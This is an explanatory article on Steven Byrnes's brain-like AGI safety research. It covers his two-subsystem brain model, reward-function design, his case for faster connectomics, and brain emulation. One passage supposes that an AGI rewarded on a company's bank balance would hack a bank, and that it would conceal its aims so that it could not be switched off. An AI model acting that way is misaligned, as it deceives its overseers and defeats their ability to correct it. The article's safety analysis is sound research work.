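# Steven Byrnes on brain-like AGI and whether mapping the brain's wiring makes AI safer

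## The 2022 series: how a brain-like AGI would work and where its motives would come from

Steven Byrnes is a physicist who now works on AI safety as a Research Fellow at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit. He studies one possible kind of future AI, a machine that learns and reasons the way the human brain does, and asks how its builders could control its motives.

In 2023 Byrnes argued that neuroscientists could make brain-like AGI safer by mapping the brain's wiring. His argument depends on a theory of the brain that he set out in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of 15 posts for readers new to the field. He revised the whole series in January 2026.

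Byrnes uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI that can do on its own what people and societies do on their own. His example, in the announcement *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, is founding a company and growing it over some years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. In January 2026, he judged that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, fell far short of that.

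Brain-like AGI is AGI whose learning and reasoning work on the same main principles as the brain's. Programmers might build it by reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out what a part does and by what algorithm, or they might discover the same principles independently. Either route counts for Byrnes, as he explains in the opening post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*. The code need not imitate individual neurons, and it can leave out whatever intelligence does not require. Some people born without a cerebellum live independently and hold jobs, so he expects engineers to skip parts like that if they can.

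Whole brain emulation, unlike brain-like AGI, means simulating one particular person's brain on a computer, accurately enough that the simulation thinks and acts as that person would. Researchers would presumably need that brain's connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. A connectome can also cover just part of a brain, and connectomics is the science and technology of making these maps. An emulation would start out with the person's motives, whereas a brain-like AGI would get its motives from its code and experience. Byrnes thinks those motives would probably be nothing like a human's.

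### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes sorts brain regions by whether they hold anything useful before they start to learn. In Post 2, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts with nothing useful. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum about 10%. At first, the outputs of these regions are no more helpful to the animal than random ones, like those of an untrained artificial neural network, and they improve only as learning adjusts the regions' connections. He calls these regions the Learning Subsystem. His 2022 figure was 96%, but he lowered it in 2024 after deciding that he had claimed too much about two deeper structures, the thalamus and the pallidum.

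A region can lack content and still have a lot of inborn structure. Genes specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between regions, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Image-recognition networks are similar. Engineers design them to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, but the networks still start from random numbers and have to learn what a cat looks like.

The rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up the Steering Subsystem, whose inborn circuits work from birth. In Post 3, *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, Byrnes compares these circuits to what programmers call business logic, the long lists of special-case rules in something like tax software. For example, one rule produces goosebumps when the body is cold, and another specifies which muscles to contract and which hormones to release when vomiting. Some of these circuits act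 without the Learning Subsystem. Mice have a brainstem detector for the expanding dark shape of an incoming bird, and it connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that the visual cortex could not do this job because it builds up its own categories during life, so the genome cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent birds.

Steering circuits do change with experience. For example, each time a mouse wins a fight, one connection in its hypothalamus strengthens and makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a computer program increasing a counter, rather than building up anything like a body of knowledge.

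Byrnes thinks the two subsystems work together as a form of model-based reinforcement learning that AI researchers have not yet invented. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score from a reward function, and shifts towards whatever scores well. "Model-based" means that the system also learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to plan.

Eating when hungry shows the whole loop. When the body runs short of nutrients, cells in the hypothalamus produce the sensation of hunger, reduce fertility and sensitivity to pain, and make getting food rewarding. If a hungry person eats a slice of cake, taste signals reach the brainstem, an inborn check detects energy-rich food, and the Steering Subsystem sends a reward to the Learning Subsystem. The learning algorithms then strengthen what was active at that moment, including the cortex's learned concept of that kind of cake.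 In Byrnes's terms, the concept gains positive valence, which makes plans involving it more attractive.

Meanwhile the cortex has learned facts that no inborn circuit could contain, such as which bakery sells the cake and when it shuts. The next time hunger comes, the cortex assembles possible plans. Learned components that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors estimate how rewarding each plan would be, and the trip to the bakery scores highest. If the cake is stale, the reward is lower than estimated, and the estimate drops. The hypothalamus, which has no concept of a bakery, supplies an innate drive, and the explicit goal of buying a cake forms in the Learning Subsystem.

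*Social agency*, a critic's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the planning half of Byrnes's account. Byrnes gives the example of wanting a particular Swedish cake. The critic thinks Byrnes just has a socially learned association between thinking about food and ordering it, with no world-model doing any planning. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour for a single cake, but they differ for situations that nobody has taught the person to handle. People invent plans in such situations at least some of the time, and a theory of general intelligence has to explain how.

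Byrnes extends the scheme to every human desire, including compassion and the wish for justice. One of his arguments is that MuZero, a game-playing program, would act at random forever and never pursue justice if it received a reward of zero for everything. This shows that a planner needs some reward, but not whether kindness needs a reward of its own or could grow out of others, such as the benefits of having allies. Rodent studies offer more direct evidence, since researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that orchestrate parenting and sociability, and others that orchestrate aggression.

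He also points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, do science and answer questions about ethics correctly while caring little about the answers. If that description is right, a mind can be generally intelligent without the usual human social motives. Part of his evidence is that he knows a couple of such people, which is weak support. But he adds that people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a well-known patient without an amygdala all combine general intelligence with unusual social drives.

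### What to write in the reward function

The programmers of a brain-like AGI could put anything in its reward function. Byrnes thinks that a few drives may be necessary for the system to become intelligent, such as curiosity and perhaps an inclination to attend to human speech. He thinks sympathy and guilt are not necessary for this, and nobody knows how the brain produces them. Programmers could also invent drives that no animal has had, such as a reward that rises with a company's bank balance.

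He expects developers to choose the made-up drives by default, because they are easy to write and would work for a while. The bank-balance reward goes wrong once the system can find methods its makers had not considered, like borrowing money or hacking the bank's website. Researchers today respond to such surprises by switching the system off, editing the reward and trying again. A sufficiently good planner would plan around that intervention, possibly by concealing its aims until nobody could switch it off. This trial and error therefore stops working at about the level of ability where mistakes become catastrophic.

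Programmers who try to write a kinder reward function face the same difficulty that the genome has with birds. Suppose they want an AGI that cares whether people live or die. The AGI will form its concepts of people and of dying during training, somewhere among its unlabelled parameters, so those concepts do not exist when the programmers write the code. Byrnes supports research on interpreting trained systems but doubts that it will be enough. An AGI would have millions of learned entries and would keep changing them as it ran, and a company that paused to inspect them would fall behind one that did not.

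Byrnes disagrees with the many people who think chatbots have already solved this problem because they usually follow instructions in a common-sense way. He argues that LLMs get both their good behaviour and most of their abilities from imitating human text. An AGI that learned mainly from reward would lack that protection. Byrnes does not claim that a safe reward function is impossible to find, and that does not follow from his argument.

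Byrnes sees two routes to a safe brain-like AGI, "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI", which he discusses in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*.

On the controlled route, developers shape the AGI's desires directly. They use labelled examples to teach it concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, then arrange for those concepts to gain positive valence, as the cake did. But learned concepts are webs of association, and those associations can conflict in unfamiliar cases. Byrnes asks whether it is helpful to talk a religious fundamentalist out of belief in a false god. Doing so fits some of what people mean by "helpful" and conflicts with the rest. An AGI would have to settle thousands of such cases in ways its makers could accept, and Byrnes admits that he has no great ideas for how to achieve this.

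The social-instinct route means finding out how the Steering Subsystem produces sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness, and adapting those circuits for an AGI's reward function. Humans show that a general intelligence can run on such drives. But humans also have drives such as jealousy and a desire for status, which developers would have to leave out without damaging the rest, and the circuitry may turn out to be messy. A good upbringing could not make up for a bad reward function. Byrnes compares the AGI to a child who leaves home and settles into whatever habits suit life in a distant city. He thinks that because the AGI would keep learning, its lasting character would depend on its reward function and the real world, and hardly at all on its early training environment.

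### Which research to speed up

Differential technology development is the policy of trying to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Byrnes applies it within neuroscience, where he separates the question of how the brain's reinforcement learning works from the question of what its reward function contains. Researchers have been able to study the learning without an account of the reward function, because almost any reward and punishment will work in an experiment, such as cheese and electric shocks for a rat. He estimates that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the learning works and almost none that directly address what the reward function contains. He thinks the neglected question matters far more for safety.

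The final post, *Conclusion: Open problems, how to help, AMA*, rates research directions on this basis. Reverse-engineering human social instincts gets five stars out of five. Working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms gets minus five, because that knowledge would let people build brain-like AGI before anyone knew how to build it safely. The January 2026 revision keeps both ratings and adds an eighth research programme, the design of reward functions as a branch of computer science, at four stars. Byrnes says he has since worked on the social instincts himself and thinks he has made progress.

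One commenter on Post 2 objected to Byrnes's low opinion of research on the brain's learning algorithms. The commenter wrote that it would be valuable for safety to know even roughly whether the brain learns by something like gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction that trains today's networks, because the answer bears on whether artificial networks could develop human-like desires at all. Byrnes answered that any safety work needing those details can wait until they are known, since many groups would by then be close to building brain-like AGI anyway, and learning the details sooner would only leave less time for other work. His answer assumes that the rest of the safety work can go ahead without the details, and that the learning side of the brain is the easier one to understand. He supported the second assumption in his May 2022 announcement, *Intro to brain like AGI safety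 series just finished*, where he compared understanding the brain well enough to build AGI with knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which is far simpler than understanding everything the trained network contains.

Byrnes gives three stars to a programme for checking whether his own neuroscience is correct. He would have given it one more, but parts of that checking come uncomfortably close to the research he rated minus five.

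### How well the two-part model holds up

Few neuroscientists have directly asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch, and Byrnes says he finds it hard to tell how many would agree with him. George Ellis and Mark Solms divided the brain in nearly the same way in a 2017 book, *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who commented on drafts of the series, calls it a "remarkable synthesis" in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

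Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby belong to a tradition called evolved modularity, which holds that natural selection equipped the mind with many specialised mechanisms. That tradition would reject the idea that the cortex begins with nothing useful. Byrnes accepts that people inherit a great deal of specific behaviour, but he attributes it to the Steering Subsystem. A bird, for instance, could inherit a standard for good song and then learn by trial and error to meet it. The adult behaviour would be innate in the ordinary sense even though a learning algorithm had produced it.

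Byrnes argues against inborn modules in the cortex itself because its regions are so alike. Vision, language and planning all use broadly similar tissue, and the simpler three-layered cortex gradually changes into the six-layered kind. A single learning algorithm with different inputs would explain this similarity. He cannot see how a uniform cortex could have inborn expertise.

People who talk of "evolutionary pretraining" answer that the cortex resembles a neural network that evolution has already trained, so the tissue could look the same everywhere while the initial strengths of its connections encoded inherited skills. Byrnes replies that some of the wiring seems to be random at small scales. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations, and he doubts that a genome of under a gigabyte could specify each connection. Genetically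 identical fruit flies differ in their equivalent wiring. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the mixed signals cannot inherit a way to use them and have to learn one.

In a comment under Post 2, a reader with neuroscience training disputed Byrnes's claim about the cortex, but not his claims about the cerebellum and the fly. The reader pointed out that when experimenters keep an animal's eyelids shut from birth, neurons in its visual cortex still respond selectively to edges at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this holds without retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that sweeps across the retina before the eyes open. The reader answered that blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex.

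Both Byrnes and the reader can use that result. The cortex is organised before it has seen anything, as the reader said, but it seems to get that way by processing activity, which Byrnes counts as learning even in the womb. His definition makes the hypothesis hard to refute with evidence from newborns, but it also makes the supporting evidence less decisive, including the finding he cites from Blumberg and Adolph (2023) that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. The reader also questioned whether a brain has any starting state at all, given that growth and learning overlap. But the reader granted that a program that learned from scratch might end up working much as a brain does, and that concession matters more for predictions about AGI than how the brain develops before birth.

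Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from years of assuming the model and finding that it could explain one fact after another. That gives other people little more than a reason to look into it. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, February 2026) provides some outside data by reviewing recent atlases of the mouse brain. The atlas teams sorted neurons by which genes each cell had switched on, and found thousands of types. The brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum had the greatest variety. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum have far more neurons, but they repeat largely the same types with modest local variation.

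Chen and Macosko describe the contrast with two power laws, in which the number of cell types in a region is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some exponent. The exponent is below one in the learning regions, so doubling the neurons less than doubles the types, and above one in the steering regions, where doubling the neurons more than doubles the types. They take this as a sign that the learning regions are a general-purpose learner that evolution enlarged by copying, while the steering regions are a collection of special-purpose circuits that it enlarged by adding new ones.

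The cell-type counts do not depend on Byrnes's theory, but Chen and Macosko's interpretation of them does. They credit him with inspiring the subsystem concept and thank him for help during the writing, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. The counts make it somewhat less plausible that the cortex is full of inherited special-purpose circuits. Distinct cell types in the retina often carry out distinct hardwired computations, so one might expect similar variety in such a cortex. But identical cell types could have different inherited patterns of connection, just as identical chips can run different software. Gene activity shows what kind of cell a neuron is, but not what it computes or whether its connections began at random, so the atlases cannot show whether the cortex learns from scratch or is pretrained by evolution. The thalamus also complicates the interpretation,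 because it is rich in cell types even though Byrnes thinks one of its main jobs is to help run the cortex's learning algorithm.

The stimulation experiments in the same review are better evidence for the claim that motives come from the Steering Subsystem. Researchers have made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseated by activating specific groups of cells. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair in one patient and shame in another. These experiments show that the circuits can trigger feelings, including social ones, though the rest of the brain may do much of the processing that follows.

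The atlases also affect estimates of how much work the five-star programme would take. Byrnes expects the circuits behind social instincts to be "relatively simple input-output functions". Chen and Macosko describe thousands of specialised cell types, most of them very rare, and conclude that researchers will have to characterise them exhaustively, because principles learned from one circuit may not apply to another. Most of those cells presumably help control functions like breathing, swallowing and body temperature. Researchers would have to find the ones that respond to other people, and in 2023 Byrnes proposed wiring maps as a way to do it.

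## The 2023 argument: wiring maps would reveal motives more than intelligence

On 30 April 2023 Byrnes published a case for speeding up connectomics, written for people who can fund the field or work in it. He concluded that faster progress would make the arrival of superhuman AGI go better, but warned that beating chance is about the most one can hope for in forecasts of this kind.

Byrnes does not make connectomes, but he relies heavily on tracer studies, their small-scale predecessor. In these studies, researchers put a dye or a virus into one spot in an animal's brain and see where it travels along the nerve fibres. He had probably read hundreds of tracer papers, and wrote that he would happily trade 20 brain-scanning papers for one of them.

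Step by step, his argument runs as follows:

1. The cortex and the other learning regions run the algorithms behind human intelligence. Once researchers understand those algorithms, somebody will build superhuman AGI almost immediately.
2. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives from which human kindness and morality grow.
3. AGI will be safer if researchers understand those drives before they understand the cortex.
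4. AGI will also be safer if researchers understand the cortex later, because that leaves more time for safety research.
5. Better connectomes would help a great deal with understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem.
6. They would help only slightly with understanding how the cortex learns.
7. Other kinds of AI will not reach superhuman AGI first, so there is time to use the results.

Therefore, faster progress in connectomics would reduce the risk from AI. Another reason Byrnes gives is that maps of whole human brains might allow emulation to arrive before brain-like AGI, but the argument about motives does not depend on this.

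### Drives first, cortex later

The order matters because Byrnes expects little time between understanding the cortex and building AGI. He does not think computing power would cause much delay. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, posted three days before the connectomics argument, he estimated that a human brain does less computation per second than one good graphics chip. Developers with the right learning algorithm could therefore start at once. If nobody had worked out how compassion arises in people, they would have to guess how to make the system feel it.

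He complains that neuroscience is heading for this bad order. Almost all of the best researchers with a talent for algorithms, he says, study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They study the steering regions only at the few spots that connect directly to the learning machinery, such as the dopamine cells of the midbrain. Even there, they study what a reward signal does, not how the brain calculates it. He offers no survey to support "almost all", so this is one well-read observer's impression. He also thinks the cortex is the easier part to understand, because its tissue is so uniform.

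Byrnes prefers that we understand the cortex later mainly because he values the extra time. The other effects of delay did not sway him strongly either way. A rival approach to AI might reach AGI first, but he could not tell whether that would be better or worse. Computer security and relations between countries might improve or worsen, chips would probably get cheaper, and each year would bring some chance of an engineered plague.

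The same concern led him to ask AI researchers not to publish ideas that bring AGI closer, whether in journals or in public code. He was also wary of the proposal, then in the news, to pause the training of giant AI models. He argued that if AGI depends on an undiscovered algorithm, a pause might shift effort from building bigger models to looking for better algorithms, and so bring AGI closer. Cheap wiring maps could also shift effort, either by drawing talented people to study the hypothalamus, as he hopes, or by drawing even more of them to the cortex.

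### Why wiring would show more about drives

Byrnes mainly argues that a wiring map provides different kinds of information about the two subsystems. In the cortex, he says, the map mostly records the parameters of a trained model. Learning has set the connections, so they reflect what one animal learned and give only indirect evidence of how it learned.

A small example from machine learning shows the problem. Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying x by a single adjustable weight, w, and its training data are the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), which lie on the line y = 2x. Gradient descent starts from a guess, such as w = 0, and repeatedly adjusts the weight to reduce the error. With a suitable step size, the weight goes from 0 to 1.4, then 1.82, then 1.946, and ends up at 2. The exact formula for the best fit divides the sum of x times y, 28, by the sum of x squared, 14, and gets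 2 in a single calculation. Someone who inspected only the finished model could not tell which method had produced its weight.

Inborn circuits do not have this problem, because the genome specifies their wiring. For example, hunger makes an animal less sensitive to pain. If the cells that detect a nutrient shortage connect to cells that dampen pain, a researcher who finds that connection has learned much of what they wanted to know.

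Byrnes says the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of such circuits, each doing a specific job in its own way, so researchers have to examine them one at a time. They have studied the circuits for hunger because it bears on obesity, but nobody has had enough reason to measure most of the others. A cheap map of both regions would include the neglected circuits as well as the well-funded ones. One commenter, a software engineer at the Princeton lab that led the mapping of an adult fruit fly's brain, agreed that connectomics might be most interesting for these regions.

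Byrnes expects researchers to need a lot of interpretation and follow-up experiments, as well as a wiring map, to explain a drive. He would like the maps to show neuropeptides (signalling molecules that can act on cells beyond the nearest synapse) and their receptors. He would also prefer maps of human brains, because he suspects that the drives behind human social life differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

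### What cortical wiring would show about learning

The example with one weight makes Byrnes's claim look stronger than it is. Suppose instead that the model has two inputs that are always equal, each with its own weight. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights equally and finishes with 1 and 1. A method that brings in a second input only when the first is not enough finishes with 2 and 0, so in this case the finished weights do contain evidence of the method.

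The evidence is ambiguous if nobody knows the weights' starting values. Gradient descent that started at 0.5 and −0.5 would end at 1.5 and 0.5, which matches neither pattern. But researchers could look for regularities across the brain's enormous number of connections.

Besides the strength of individual connections, a connectome shows the brain's architecture, meaning which areas and layers send signals to which others. It can also help distinguish cell types by their shape and the cells they connect to, and it can reveal motifs, which are small wiring patterns that recur throughout the tissue. All of these constrain theories of learning. If the cortex learns from error signals, for example, some pathway has to carry those signals to the synapses that change. A map might show that no suitable pathway exists, or that one repeats in every region. Either finding would shorten the list of possible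 algorithms, and Byrnes wants that kind of knowledge to arrive late.

Maps are more informative when researchers combine them with recordings of brain activity. Another commenter pointed to MICrONS, a dataset covering about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. It includes more than 500 million synapses and the activity of more than 70,000 neurons, so researchers can compare what a cell responds to with what it connects to. MICrONS covers only cortex, but the commenter hoped for similar studies of how mice are capable of empathy, which would serve Byrnes's purpose.

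Byrnes doubted that radically better maps of cortical wiring would add much to what people already knew, though he did not deny that the wiring contains clues. By his rough estimate, neuroscientists had already published hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex. They also had a connectome of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and a human equivalent was on the way.

The reply is most convincing when applied to more data of the same kind, because if the cortex is as uniform as Byrnes thinks, one cubic millimetre should already contain many of its recurring patterns. It is less convincing when applied to data that only cheap mapping would make possible. For example, researchers could map many animals, some before they learned a task and some afterwards, and look for systematic differences in their connections. That would come closer to observing the learning algorithm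 at work than any single map of an adult brain could.

### Which effect has to be larger

Byrnes's conclusion holds only if understanding human drives sooner increases safety more than understanding the cortex sooner reduces it. He gives no numbers for either effect. His claim that maps would help more with drives is not enough to establish the conclusion, because a month's head start on drives might not increase safety as much as a month's head start on the cortex reduces it.

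Suppose, for illustration, that cheap maps brought forward the understanding of drives by five years and the arrival of AGI by three months. That would be a net benefit unless each month of lost preparation did more harm than 20 months of earlier knowledge did good. In his 2022 series, Byrnes gave research on social instincts five stars and research on the cortex's learning algorithms minus five, which suggests that he weighs the two about equally. But he was rating research programmes, so his ratings don't measure the value of a month gained or lost.

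The benefit also depends on timing. Knowledge of human drives helps only if developers have it when they write the reward function, whereas losing preparation time does harm in every case. Byrnes says that the cortex is easier to understand and attracts more of the talent. If work on the cortex is decades ahead, cutting five years off the work on drives might achieve nothing. Connectomics does the most good if the two would finish at about the same time, or if partial results would be useful, such as a rough account of how one circuit produces sympathy.

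### Whether other AI gets there first

This argument assumes that brain-like AGI is the kind to worry about. In April 2023 Byrnes expected LLMs to plateau before they could transform the world. If he was wrong, he expected them to reach superhuman AGI "so soon that no other research program will matter". He kept his main reasons for expecting a plateau to himself, in case they helped somebody build AGI.

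LLMs have kept improving since then. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* saying he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He compared LLMs to chess programs, which get much better with every version but are still not going to take over the world. He wrote that he should have said LLMs might keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others, and that they cannot transform the world without those other abilities.

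Byrnes explained part of his thinking in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, from July 2026. Developers first train an LLM to imitate text, most of it written by people. Many then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Byrnes argues that the imitation stage supplies far more of the model's ability. He estimates that even if reinforcement learning took up half of the computing, it might contribute only 0.01% of the information the model absorbs. To the extent that the ability comes from imitation, he expects LLMs to do best where people have already provided the concepts.

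Readers objected that a model's methods of reasoning may take up little space compared with its store of facts, yet have far more influence on what it can do. In one of Byrnes's own examples of a small change with a large effect, a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and reinforcement learning raises the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 95%. The chance of solving the whole problem rises from one in a hundred billion billion to about 36%. Byrnes agrees that this makes a great practical difference, but he does not think the model has discovered a new way to solve the problem.

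In the comments he applied the same view to the mathematical results that LLMs had produced by then. He said mathematicians could follow them quickly using ideas they already had, whereas a student needs years to master an advanced field. He contrasted these results with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself and surpassed centuries of human knowledge after training runs of up to 72 hours.

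Byrnes was thinking mainly of an LLM's result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. As he understood it, the model's written reasoning for other results, such as one on the Jacobian conjecture, had not come out, and mathematicians were still a bit puzzled about how the model had found the answer. A reader objected that mathematical discoveries are very often one small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes replied that this describes only small steps, whereas mathematicians built whole bodies of theory over 200 years. Both points can be true. A proof that experts follow quickly may still be original, so their quick understanding is weak evidence about how far LLMs can go beyond human ideas.

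Byrnes similarly predicts that LLMs will always be worse than humans at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI, and expects them to help in roughly the way good software tools do. One commenter accepted this as a description of the LLMs of 2026, but thought AI companies could plausibly improve them step by step into dangerous AGI over several years, without first inventing a new kind of AI.

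Byrnes's definition of AGI also makes his view compatible with spectacular AI results in mathematics. He set out the definition in a post on 20 July 2026, *What do I mean by “Artificial General Intelligence”?*, and discussed it further that month. To qualify, a machine must be able to work out how to do things that nobody has done before, over long periods and without instructions. In his view, a machine that could perform every task Jeff Bezos ever carried out at Amazon would still fall short, because Bezos's main value lay in working out what to do next. With a mathematical conjecture, by contrast, what counts as success is already precisely defined.

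This is a reasonable distinction, but it makes his prediction hard to test before somebody builds AGI. He says that LLMs lack a human kind of "figuring things out", and will lack it "not now and not ever", but he acknowledges that he doesn't defend this opinion. The past three and a half years also count against his 2023 claim that LLMs would either plateau or reach AGI almost at once. LLMs could improve steadily for many years before reaching AGI, which would leave time for other research to matter.

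In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (January 2026), Byrnes wrote that he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though it might come earlier or later.

If LLMs or systems built from them become superhuman AGI in the next few years, connectomics will do little to help or harm safety. The maps will come too late to influence anyone's reward function, and clues about the cortex will add little danger once another kind of AGI exists. The main loss will be the money and effort that could have gone to more urgent safety work.

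If LLMs fall short of AGI but greatly accelerate research, brain-like AGI could arrive near the early end of Byrnes's range or before it. AI could help interpret the maps, but it might speed up research on learning algorithms more. Researchers can test many ideas for learning algorithms on a computer, while finding out what a hypothalamic circuit does takes tissue, animals and slow experiments. Connectomics would then have to produce useful results about drives very quickly to justify any help it gave to people studying the cortex.

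If LLMs stall at the abilities Byrnes has in mind and do little to speed up the search for a successor, his argument applies in full. Maps of human brains that arrived in the 2030s could inform the design of an AGI built in the 2040s. There might be even more time than he expects. One commenter pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and still has not found the brain's core algorithm for intelligence, if there is one. The commenter saw no strong reason to expect a much better kind of AI within five or ten years. A long wait would give researchers more time to trace the circuits behind human drives, but also to extract a learning algorithm from maps of the cortex.

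## Whether brain emulation could come before brain-like AGI, 2023 to 2026

Byrnes's other reason in 2023 for wanting faster connectomics was that an early map of a whole human brain might let brain emulation arrive at about the same time as brain-like AGI, or slightly before.

Emulation attracts safety researchers because they would know roughly what to expect. An emulation would have the motives and roughly the abilities of the person it copied, whereas a new AGI might have abilities that nobody had measured.

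Byrnes lists three things people could do with emulations. They could run many at high speed, in comfortable virtual surroundings, and let them spend subjective centuries working on AGI safety. Governments could legalise emulations and ban every other kind of AGI forever, which he considers possible in principle. Or engineers could start from an emulation and build something more powerful, keeping its innate drives but giving it far more cortex, though he does not know whether that would work or be safe.

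### The worry that the research would backfire

Researchers who learn enough to emulate a brain will probably learn enough to build brain-like AGI along the way, and somebody will then build it. Byrnes says this is why people worried about AI have traditionally thought it desirable but unrealistic for emulation to come first. He cites a report from the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, as an example.

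Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares emulation with two other routes to AGI. Programmers could design a system from scratch, or they could borrow some of the brain's main features. Eth calls the second route neuromorphic AGI, and it largely overlaps with Byrnes's brain-like AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had ranked neuromorphic AGI as the least safe of the three. It would be messier than a system designed from scratch, making it harder to give it chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that comes with copying a person. Eth draws the result as a J-shaped curve, in which expected safety falls as machines become more like a brain, then rises steeply as they come close to being a copy of one.

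Bostrom concluded that it might be better to promote AGI designed from scratch even if emulation is safer, because work on emulation also advances neuromorphic AGI. Eth accepts this as a general rule but proposes an exception for tiny probes that could record inside a living brain. He expects the probes to favour emulation because it depends on details, while neuromorphic AGI depends on concepts. But he also expects them to greatly help neuroscience in general, which he says is one of the two things neuromorphic AGI needs. Connectomes have the same problem, since a tool that is essential for emulation can still help neuromorphic AGI arrive first.

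### How an early connectome could change the order

Byrnes had been very sceptical of emulation until he considered what would happen if the brain's wiring were mapped first. If complete human connectomes were already available, a team could begin an emulation as soon as anyone understood the brain well enough to build AGI. Emulation would then arrive at about the same time as other brain-like AGI, instead of long after it. With enough effort, secrecy and luck, the team might get a year or two in which emulations existed and other brain-like AGI did not.

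How much emulations could do with that lead depends on how fast they run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a sceptical memo, estimates a top speed of about five times a person's, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour for each emulation. At that speed, a two-year lead would give each emulation ten years to think. Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote a book about a society of emulations, has estimated a typical speed of about 1,000 times a person's, which would give each one 2,000 years. The plan of waiting for subjective centuries of safety research would need a speed more like Hanson's.

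The map would not be enough to start an emulation running. It leaves out the brain's non-neuronal cells, the information that neurons store in the activity of their genes, and chemical signals that travel outside synapses. Byrnes thinks it is hopeless to measure and simulate everything at that level, so researchers have to know which details matter. For each part of the brain, he says, they need:

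- observations that narrow down the possibilities, such as connectomes, recordings and studies of brain damage
- ideas about what that part is designed to do
- an understanding of which algorithms could plausibly do it
- enough working hours to fit all of this together.

A connectome supplies some of the observations and none of the rest.

Byrnes also gives four reasons why emulation might take years longer than AGI even after the connectome is mapped. First, the natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from the way neurons run them, so engineers would have to translate a person's memories into a new format and might lose some. Second, AGI developers could fill gaps in their knowledge with artificial components, while emulation developers would have to wait for the real ones. Third, emulation might need data that the connectome does not contain. Fourth, an adult brain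 has learned to control one particular body and might cope badly without that body, though people do adapt to paralysis.

None of these problems would delay brain-like AGI, so any of them could make emulation arrive after it rather than at about the same time. Missing data could be the most serious problem. Scanning at this resolution destroys the brain, so, as the memo points out, a team that later discovers it needed another molecular marker cannot rescan the same brain.

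The safety of an emulation also depends on its innate drives. If researchers emulate someone after they understand the cortex but before they understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, the result might be as clever as the original person but lack whatever made that person safe. Byrnes suggests, without much confidence, that researchers could run such a mind for a minute or so and ask it what feels wrong. If they understand the drives first, he expects both emulation and brain-like AGI to be much safer, but he still prefers emulation because nobody would have to train it from scratch.

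Eth is less worried about errors because the brain withstands small disturbances. This seems true of only some errors. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but antidepressants change how people process emotion, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory. By the memo's reasoning, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might have a changed personality, like the original person after long exposure to a drug. That would be a large error for anyone emulating a person mainly for their character.

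### Copying a brain without understanding it

Some people think that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it works. The researchers would measure how each kind of neuron turns inputs into outputs and how the neurons connect, then run the simulation. Byrnes associates this view with Hanson and with davidad, a researcher who once worked on emulating a worm, though Byrnes warns that he may be misreading them.

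Byrnes would like it to be possible to copy a brain without understanding it, because such a copy would be hard to misuse. It could think as the person did, but anyone who tampered with it would probably break it. If researchers understood the brain's algorithms, other people could use them to train a new mind with ten times as many neurons in its cortex and only one drive, to raise a company's share price.

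In his November 2023 post *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he explained why he expects the approach to fail. One example is breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the breast release milk. Someone who knows what these cells are for can imitate them with one line of code that emits a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

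Researchers took decades to reproduce the same behaviour from individual neurons, even though these neurons are unusually easy to study. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and colleagues produced a working model in 2008. In it, the neurons release oxytocin and another signalling chemical from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as a neuron's inputs. The chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue without crossing synapses, so a wiring map would not show this signalling. Leng's group knew it was looking for bursts, but a team copying a whole brain without understanding it would not know that the bursts were missing.

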